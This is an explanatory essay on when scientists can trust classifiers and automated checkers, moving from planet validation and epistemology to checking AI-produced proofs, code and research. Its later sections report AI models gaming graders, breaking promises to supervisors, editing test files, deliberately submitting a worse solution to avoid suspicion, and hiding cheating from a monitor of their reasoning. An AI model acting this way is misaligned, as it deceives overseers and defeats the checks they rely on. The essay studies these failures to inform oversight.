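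They are more worried about the simulations that would supply the training examples. Researchers do not fully understand why their simulations of hot gas around the Milky Way's central black hole succeed in some respects and fail in others, and a network trained on them could reproduce their errors. RAVEN faces a similar risk because it depends on simulated planets, though the physics of a transit is much simpler.

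When astronomers accept a planet on a classifier's verdict, they have no independent check on that planet. They can check the same classifier on brighter stars, where they can measure planets' masses, but they then have to argue that it is also reliable for faint stars.

### Reliability as a reason for trust

Durán and Formanek base their answer on reliabilism, a theory of justification associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Their version, computational reliabilism, applies this to computers: a scientist is justified in believing a result if a reliable computation produced it. In Goldman's theory, the believer need not know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that a scientist who calls a method reliable must be able to give reasons, and they list four kinds:

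| Ground for trust | What it involves | An example from planet searches |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program does the intended calculation and that its results match measurements | RAVEN's test on 1,361 real candidates |
| Robustness | Seeing whether differently built models agree | The 2020 requirement that four classifiers and vespa all accept a planet |
| History | Knowing which methods have worked or failed before | The false planets that vespa accepted |
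| Expert knowledge | Relying on the judgment of people who know the subject | The Warwick team's inspection by eye |

Durán and Formanek consider the first kind strong and expert knowledge weak on its own. Robustness means little if the models share a flaw, as they may have in 2020, when vespa had supplied many of the classifiers' training labels. The reasons also need support. RAVEN's test, for instance, relied on labels that came partly from older programs. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

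*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone does not make a classifier reliable. Durán's example is a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to recognise criminals from about 1,850 identity photographs. Given one random photograph from the criminal group and one from the other group, the network would rank the first higher 95.4% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not just memorised the pictures.

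Durán still thinks this network's output does not justify believing that anyone is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted science connects these with the shape of a face. He therefore also asks whether a classifier fits established knowledge and whether other scientists have scrutinised it. Planet classifiers fit established knowledge well, because astronomers know why a planet dims its star.

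### Which group a planet belongs to

A method can be reliable for one group of cases and unreliable for another. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' judgment.

Suppose a planet classifier accepts 1,000 signals:

| Group | Accepted | False | Share that are planets |
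|---|---|---|---|
| All signals | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Small planets | 900 | 2 | 99.8% |
| Giant planets | 100 | 8 | 92% |

The table gives both 99% and 92% for the same giant planet, depending on which group it is counted in. The narrower group seems the better choice, but astronomers could narrow it further, to giants on short orbits or giants around old stars, until too few cases remain for the percentage to mean anything. The choice of group matters because all five false planets that scored at least 0.99 in RAVEN's test seemed to be giants.

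Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Buchholz (2023) argues in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* that deep networks can sometimes overcome it. Roth and Tolbert (2025) disagree in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, because equally accurate networks often give the same case different probabilities. They argue that the problem has no general solution for a single case.

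They are more hopeful about methods that make many predictions. A model is consistent with a group if the average probability it gives the members matches the share that turn out to be real. The classifier in the table fails this test for giants if it gives them an average of 99%. Developers can require consistency for many overlapping groups at once, which computer scientists call multicalibration. If two models disagree about many cases, those cases also form a group, and at least one of the models must be wrong about it on average. Researchers can identify that model and correct it.

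To check a classifier's reliability on disputed cases, scientists need to know the truth about a fair sample of them. Geneticists can get such a sample for genes with enough well-understood variants. Armstrong's team found hundreds of Kepler signals on which its classifier and the statistical tool vespa gave opposite verdicts, but many Kepler stars are too faint for the mass measurements that could confirm whether the signals come from planets.

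The choice of group limits what a good record can support, though it does not refute computational reliabilism. The record has to come from cases similar to the one in question, and scientists have to argue about which cases count as similar. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states the theory in a form that allows for this. Reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" to use an output, meaning reasons that new information can cancel, such as learning that a candidate is a giant.

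### Lottery tickets and planets

A method can also have an excellent record without providing evidence about any particular case. A program that labels every lottery ticket a loser is almost always right. Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, uses a lottery case to argue against defining justification as a high share of true results. Applied to classifiers, the argument runs:

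1. A person who holds one ticket in a fair lottery of a million does not know that it has lost until the result is out, although the probability is 99.9999%.
2. A person who reads the result in a newspaper does know, even if the chance of a misprint makes the probability no higher.
3. So knowledge takes something more than a high probability.
4. A classifier's verdict offers only a high probability.
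5. So the verdict does not give knowledge.

Nelkin argues in *The lottery paradox, knowledge and rationality* that it is not even rational to believe that a lottery ticket will lose, because the evidence is purely statistical. *Nelkin on the lottery paradox* (2003) replies that she has not shown that her solution is more general than the ones she criticises.

Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be* adapts an earlier example. A computer picks a random number that turns its screen red one time in a million and blue otherwise. The owner knows these odds but has not looked at the screen. Bruce knows nothing about the random number, but he walks in and sees a blue screen. Bruce is more likely to be wrong, because his eyesight could be faulty or the lighting misleading. Yet Smith thinks that only Bruce is justified in believing that the screen is blue, because if he is wrong, something must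 have interfered to explain the error, whereas the owner could be wrong just because the unlikely number came up.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) offers a different test. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose a bus causes an accident, and a witness who is right 70% of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Courts accept this as evidence. If instead the only evidence is that the company owns 70% of the buses in the area, courts usually refuse to find against it. Had another company's bus caused the accident, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company's market share would have been the same.

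A planet validated at 99.5% has both kinds of support. In the 2020 Kepler method, planets are about twice as common as all the false explanations together, so the probability of a planet is about 67% before anyone looks at the dip. This part resembles the market share. The dip then raises the odds from about 2 to 1 to about 199 to 1. This part resembles the witness, because it depends on the light of that particular star. If an ordinary eclipsing binary had caused the dip, the classifier would probably have given it a low score, so the fourth premise is wrong about the most common kind of false positive.

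The classifier would give a brown dwarf the same score as a giant planet of the same width. The dip in the star's light therefore cannot support the belief that the object is a planet rather than a brown dwarf, and astronomers can rely only on how common each is.

The verdict that an impurity is harmless depends even more on the base rate, because the two programs cleared about four in ten of the mutagens in the companies' collection.

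### Graded confidence and plain facts

Scientists could reply that they do not need knowledge in this sense. An astronomer can be 99.5% confident that a planet exists and act accordingly. Smith accepts that believing something is different from believing that it is probable, and that a person who believes only that it is probable has made no mistake if it turns out to be false.

Enoch and colleagues support this reply, despite their own account of why statistical evidence seems inferior. They imagine choosing between two criminal court systems for one's children to live under. One convicts only on evidence that gives knowledge, while the other convicts fewer innocent people. They say that preferring the first would be "epistemological fetishism". By the same reasoning, a catalogue with 0.5% false planets is better than one with 2%, even if the second relies on a supposedly better kind of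 evidence.

But people seldom use a catalogue entry as a probability. The NASA archive marks validated planets "confirmed", and developers have used its entries as labels, without probabilities, to train new classifiers. If each of the 469 planets validated with trained classifiers had a 99.5% probability of being real, and the errors were independent, the chance that all of them were real would be 0.995 to the power of 469, or about 10%. Someone who accepts each planet as a fact would therefore have to accept that the whole list is correct, which is probably false.

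Relying on base rates can also make an argument circular. Astronomers use estimates of how common planets are to validate new ones. If they then count the validated planets to measure how common planets are, the result partly depends on the original estimate. Confirming planets by measuring their mass avoids this problem.

The reply therefore works only if each entry keeps its probability and people use it. Gravitational-wave astronomers and the Dark Energy Survey already do this. Planet catalogues could too, although their users would also need to know which base rates went into each probability.

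### The cost of each kind of mistake

Somebody still has to decide when a probability is high enough to act on. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot make this decision on evidence alone. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to judge whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner thought we should demand stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of making a harmful mistake in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

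If the probabilities are calibrated, the rule from the first section converts an acceptance threshold into a ratio of the harm of a false acceptance to the harm of a missed case. The ratio is 99 to 1 for astronomers' 99% threshold but only 9 to 1 for geneticists, who call a variant likely pathogenic at 90%. A stricter threshold makes sense for planets because one that narrowly misses it stays on the list of candidates and little is lost, while a missed diagnosis can leave a patient without treatment.

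The same rule raises a harder question about impurities. About 8% of the chemicals that both programs cleared were mutagens. Accepting that risk makes sense only if wrongly clearing a chemical is at most about 11 times as bad as wrongly holding one back. Holding one back may mean only an extra laboratory test. If the share of mutagens among real impurities that both programs clear is nearer 2.3%, the limit rises to about 42 times. Regulators can also point to the small doses and their cautious assumptions about cancer, but the ICH M7 guideline does not derive its rule from a comparison of the two errors.

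The five-sigma threshold does not fit the formula, because it is not the probability that a discovery is real. A strict threshold is still reasonable, because a false claim of a new particle can occupy physicists for years, while waiting for more data usually does much less harm. Most such claims are also implausible to begin with, which would be a reason for caution even if mistakes did no harm.

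The consequences of errors can help to justify different thresholds, but they do not fully explain how the thresholds arose. Astronomers adopted 99% largely because earlier papers had used it.

In 1956 Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people weigh the consequences. Rudner had already answered that settling on a probability also means accepting the claim that it is right. Classifiers illustrate his point, since developers have to decide which base rates to use and when a calibration test is good enough.

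Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to decisions made long before the final result. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours makes the chemical look more dangerous than counting them as harmless. People who label doubtful training examples for a classifier face the same choice, and their labels affect every later verdict, even if users can choose their own threshold.

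Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that higher stakes call for stricter tests against the outside world and for more transparency. On this view, a network acceptable for counting planets might be too opaque for clearing drug impurities, even at the same error rate. Smart, James and colleagues argue that reliability alone cannot morally justify using a classifier when its mistakes harm people. They want people to follow dependable procedures of their own when they use its output. ICH M7, the guideline on mutagenic impurities in drugs, does not require expert review when both prediction programs find nothing wrong, so it requires no review of a mutagen that both miss.

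## What carries over to AI systems whose work people cannot fully check

AI systems now produce proofs, programs and research faster than people can check them, so users often accept the work because another program has approved it. In the sciences, acceptance of this kind has worked best under four conditions:

- Researchers know the main ways in which a case can be false.
- They have tested the method on planted cases that they know to be false.
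- They have checked some of the accepted cases with an independent measurement.
- The cases do not adapt to the checker.

Genetic laboratories come close to meeting all four when they let a classifier decide which sequencing calls need a second test. For one thing, a patient's DNA stays the same whatever the classifier looks for. An AI model may change in response to the program that checks its work, because developers often train the model on that program's verdicts.

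### What a proof checker can establish

Mathematics comes closest to having a complete list of ways to be wrong. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language whose small built-in program, the kernel, checks whether each step follows from earlier ones. The kernel applies fixed logical rules, not rules learned from examples, and accepts or rejects a proof without scoring it.

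A proof in Lean can still mislead people if its author skipped a step. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the placeholder "sorry", which stands in for a missing argument and lets Lean accept everything built on it. Anyone can search the code for such placeholders and for unusual extra assumptions. The kernel may also have a bug that lets a false statement pass. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, mentions that Lean has had one such bug and could have more. Rechecking the proof with a separately written kernel reduces this risk.

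The hardest mistake to catch is a formal statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. Lean would accept a proof that every odd number divisible by 4 is prime, because no odd number is divisible by 4. A similar slip is much harder to spot in a theorem that depends on dozens of technical definitions. A person has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, though this is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

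### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

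OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Xena points out that none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because all three withdrawals trace back to a single error, and a random error would have had about a 55% chance of occurring in a manuscript without Lean code. Another 14 proofs needed repairs within days, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research mathematics. As with the refuted planets, these cases give a minimum number of errors, not an error rate.

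Even where there is Lean code, it may not cover the main result. In a post on the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a count from the Xena post that for about 38 of 290 theorems, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One manuscript is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries, already an impressive result, but not the conjecture itself. Anyone who assumed that all 290 main theorems were computer-checked would be mistaken about roughly 13% of them, even if Lean's checking were flawless.

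Somebody still needs to compare the formal statements of the remaining theorems with the original problems. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the two matched. In November, Xena noted that nobody had systematically tested this release in the ways AI-written Lean code requires.

### Tests that reject correct code

Programmers usually check code with tests, which run it on examples with known answers. Tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to include, and they can be wrong.

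SWE-bench Verified, long a leading benchmark for AI coding, has 500 tasks taken from real open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the project's code, and hidden tests determine whether the change works. The benchmark is called "Verified" because professional developers screened the tasks in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported on 138 of the tasks that its o3 model had often failed. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws. In about 36% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't, such as a function name that wasn't in the description. In another 19%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

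OpenAI had picked 138 tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate among them is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were flawed. These flaws matter more as models improve. They could account for at most 27% of the failures of a weak model that fails 300 tasks, but up to 82% of the failures of a strong model that fails 100.

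OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and their solutions during training. Faulty tests can reward this leakage, because a model that has memorised the original solution will use the function name that the tests expect, while one that solves the problem in its own way may fail.

The tests also accept some bad code. You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu found in 2025 that 7.8% of the changes SWE-bench counted as correct failed the projects' full test suites. The benchmark had run only some of those tests.

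### Planted errors and second opinions

Researchers can test AI systems with planted false cases, much as they test programs that identify proteins. In 2025 Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev altered competition problems so that the statements to prove were false. The best model they tested, GPT-5, treated the false statement as true 29% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is out of date, but the method is still useful. Checking proofs in Lean guards against this error, because a sound kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement, however persuasive the writing.

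For code, testers can insert known bugs and count how many an AI reviewer finds. For research, they can give an AI system a dataset with shuffled labels, in which any discovery must be false, as in the LHC Olympics box that contained no new particle. These tests don't cover mistakes that nobody has thought of, such as those in the cancer microbiome paper, and this limitation is greater for open-ended conclusions than for proofs or code.

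Asking a second AI model to check the first is easy, but the check may not be independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models trained on similar data can share mistakes, just as vespa and the classifiers trained on its planets could. Running a program in real use or repeating an experiment is a better check because a mistake in the AI's reasoning does not affect the outcome.

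### Planet searches by AI agents

Two amateurs' searches for planets show how these conditions apply to AI research. OpenAI's *Searching for distant planets with Astra* describes how they used the company's AI to search public telescope data.

*Two Amateur Astronomers Used OpenAI's Codex and Astra* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the results of two planet searches. Kevin Bond, an engineer at OpenAI, had the coding agent Codex compare published search methods and combine them into a program. He ran it on about 100,000 Kepler stars, and it flagged more than 200 signals, including ten known planets. Ethan Byrd, the founder of a software company, used the model Astra to search data on about 19 million stars, mainly from TESS, and got 49 candidates from the first pass.

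Bond took the ten known planets as evidence that the program could recognise the right kind of signal. Like planted true cases, they can't be used to measure how many of the other signals are false. To estimate that, Bond could turn the brightness records upside down, so that dips become peaks, and count how many "planets" the program still finds. The Kepler team used this method to measure false alarms.

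An astronomer at the SETI Institute reran the search and found the same two signals Bond had singled out, which makes a programming mistake less likely. But both searches used Kepler's data, so the second was not an independent measurement.

The stars don't change in response to the search, but Codex could still fit the search program to the data. It repeatedly changed the code and tested whether the search improved. If it judged improvement by how many known planets the search recovered, it was tuning the program to those planets, and they were no longer a fair test.

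OpenAI says none of the signals is a confirmed planet and confirmation could take months or years. The agents therefore only helped people choose what to examine next. Byrd has sent one candidate to researchers on the TESS mission and is preparing two more.

### Models trained against a grader

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that aims for high scores will act just like one that does what its developers want. The two models will act differently only when getting a high score conflicts with doing what the developers want.

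In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a way to create that conflict. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences.

Researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy wrote in the style that its documents described as the grader's preference, the model was reward-seeking.

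The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described what the grader and the users liked but never showed an AI model acting on it, so the copies had no example to imitate. If the researchers had put the preferences in the instructions instead, a model might have identified the instructions as a test and given the answer testers seemed to want.

The first test of the method used three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, so the right answer for each was known. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for two of the models, but for the model trained to please users, it wrongly ranked the grader slightly above users.

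The team tested four versions of o3, saved at different points in a single training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, behaviour changed much less.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using the tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

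| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two columns together show that the trained model's honesty depended on the grader. A tester who saw only the "honesty" column would conclude that training had made the model more honest, since it broke 9% of its promises instead of 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

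The team also examined two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to pass coding tests by any means. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. This training increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

These numbers don't measure how often current models behave this way in ordinary use. The o3 results come from one training run of an older model, mostly on short tasks, and the rise was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. But the experiment is good evidence that training against a grader can violate the fourth condition.

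It also weakens the second condition, because a model may treat a planted case as one that will be graded. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic in which a model gained access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Why repeated attempts defeat some checkers

Suppose a trained grader wrongly accepts one in 100 bad solutions. If a model can try 100 different bad solutions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. In reinforcement learning, the model makes far more attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat the ones that pass. The grader's error rate on ordinary solutions is therefore a poor guide to how often it will wrongly accept solutions from a model trained against it. Physicists have a similar problem when they look for a bump in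 many parts of their data.

A sound proof checker does not weaken in this way. If it accepts no invalid proofs, a million attempts are no more likely to get one through than a single attempt. But repeated attempts can still expose a bug in the checker or a flaw in the formal statement.

| Checker | How it decides | What can wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|
| Trained grader | By a score learned from examples | Work that only resembles good work |
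| Tests for code | By running the code on chosen examples | Code that fails on other examples, or code that alters the tests |
| Proof checker | By fixed logical rules | A proof of the wrong statement, or one that exploits a bug |

In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a trained checker can stop detecting cheating when a model is trained against it. They had one language model check another for cheating on coding tasks. The checker caught 95% of the cheating when it read the other model's written reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the model's actions. The team then penalised the second model in training whenever the checker found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer showed it. The team advised developers not to train directly against such a checker, even though this means giving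 up a possible way to improve the model.

RAVEN can misclassify a brown dwarf, but planet classifiers have never had to judge objects that adapt to get past them.

### How many random checks people need

People can still check a random sample of an AI system's work. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p of approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with finding no errors.

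| Random checks with no errors | Highest likely error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% |

Finding one error in 300 checks, rather than none, raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, they need about 600 checks that find no errors to support a limit of 1%.

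Checking 300 outputs may be practical for short pieces of code. If a specialist needs a week to check each mathematics paper, 300 papers would take nearly six years of work. Most audits are too small to reliably detect rare but serious failures. If a system sabotages one task in 10,000, a random check of 3,000 tasks has only a 26% chance of including at least one sabotaged task.

The sample of work that people check has to be random, and drawing it after the system has finished is safest. If a model could identify in advance which tasks people would check, it might behave better on those, and the sample would no longer be exchangeable with the rest. Drawing the sample afterwards doesn't help with errors that reviewers can't see, and a model trained on the audit results could learn to produce more of those errors.

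### Combining human and machine checks

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets more out of a small human sample. It starts with a machine's labels for every case and uses the human sample to correct the machine's average error:

estimate = average machine label on all cases + average (human label − machine label) on the checked cases

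Suppose an AI system has written 10,000 code changes, and a trained checker flags 4.5% of them as faulty. People review a random 400 and find that 24, or 6%, are faulty. The checker flagged 14 of those 24 and two sound changes, for a total of 16, or 4% of the sample. The checker's rate in the sample is therefore two percentage points too low. Adding those two points to 4.5% gives a corrected estimate of 6.5% for all 10,000 changes.

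The 95% margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points. With the human reviews alone it would be about 2.3 points, and people would need to review roughly 700 changes to match the combined method. The checker's labels alone would give an estimate of 4.5%, and labelling millions more changes would not correct the error in that estimate.

The estimate remains valid even if the checker is poor, as long as the human sample is random and the human labels are right. If the checker approved everything, the formula would return the result from the human sample, and the machine labels would add nothing.

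The method estimates an average and does not certify any particular change. In the example, about 650 of the 10,000 changes are faulty. The checker flagged about 390 of those, so it approved around 260 faulty changes. A company could use the estimate to decide whether the system is good enough, but a programmer who depends on one particular change still has to check it.

### Whether automated checks can replace human review

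The best case for automated checking comes from mathematics. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no researcher can personally verify every result. In it, Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, says mathematicians value being able to work with people they have never met. They can divide a proof among many contributors because Lean's kernel checks each part, whoever wrote it.

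Some journals already publish work of this kind. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how a system built by the company Axiom translates a problem into Lean and writes a proof, and a separate checker then verifies every step. Human mathematicians add an explanation, but people don't have to read the proof line by line to find out whether it is valid.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are among Lean's most experienced users and are generally optimistic about AI. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), they support putting much more of mathematics into Lean but object to doing it as fast as possible. They argue that the effort, if done poorly, would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI likewise called the October release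 "the beginning, not the completion".

These positions are largely compatible. A proof checker can take over checking each step, which it does better than people, but it cannot judge whether a definition captures the right idea or whether a result is worth having.

The case for human review is stronger for code, because passing the tests establishes much less. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, which the test results alone could not have shown. The changes came from models released up to 2025, so newer models may do better.

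No tool checks research conclusions the way Lean checks proofs. An AI system could write a correct proof about a statistical method and then apply the method to contaminated samples. To find that mistake, someone would have to ask where the samples came from or run a new experiment.
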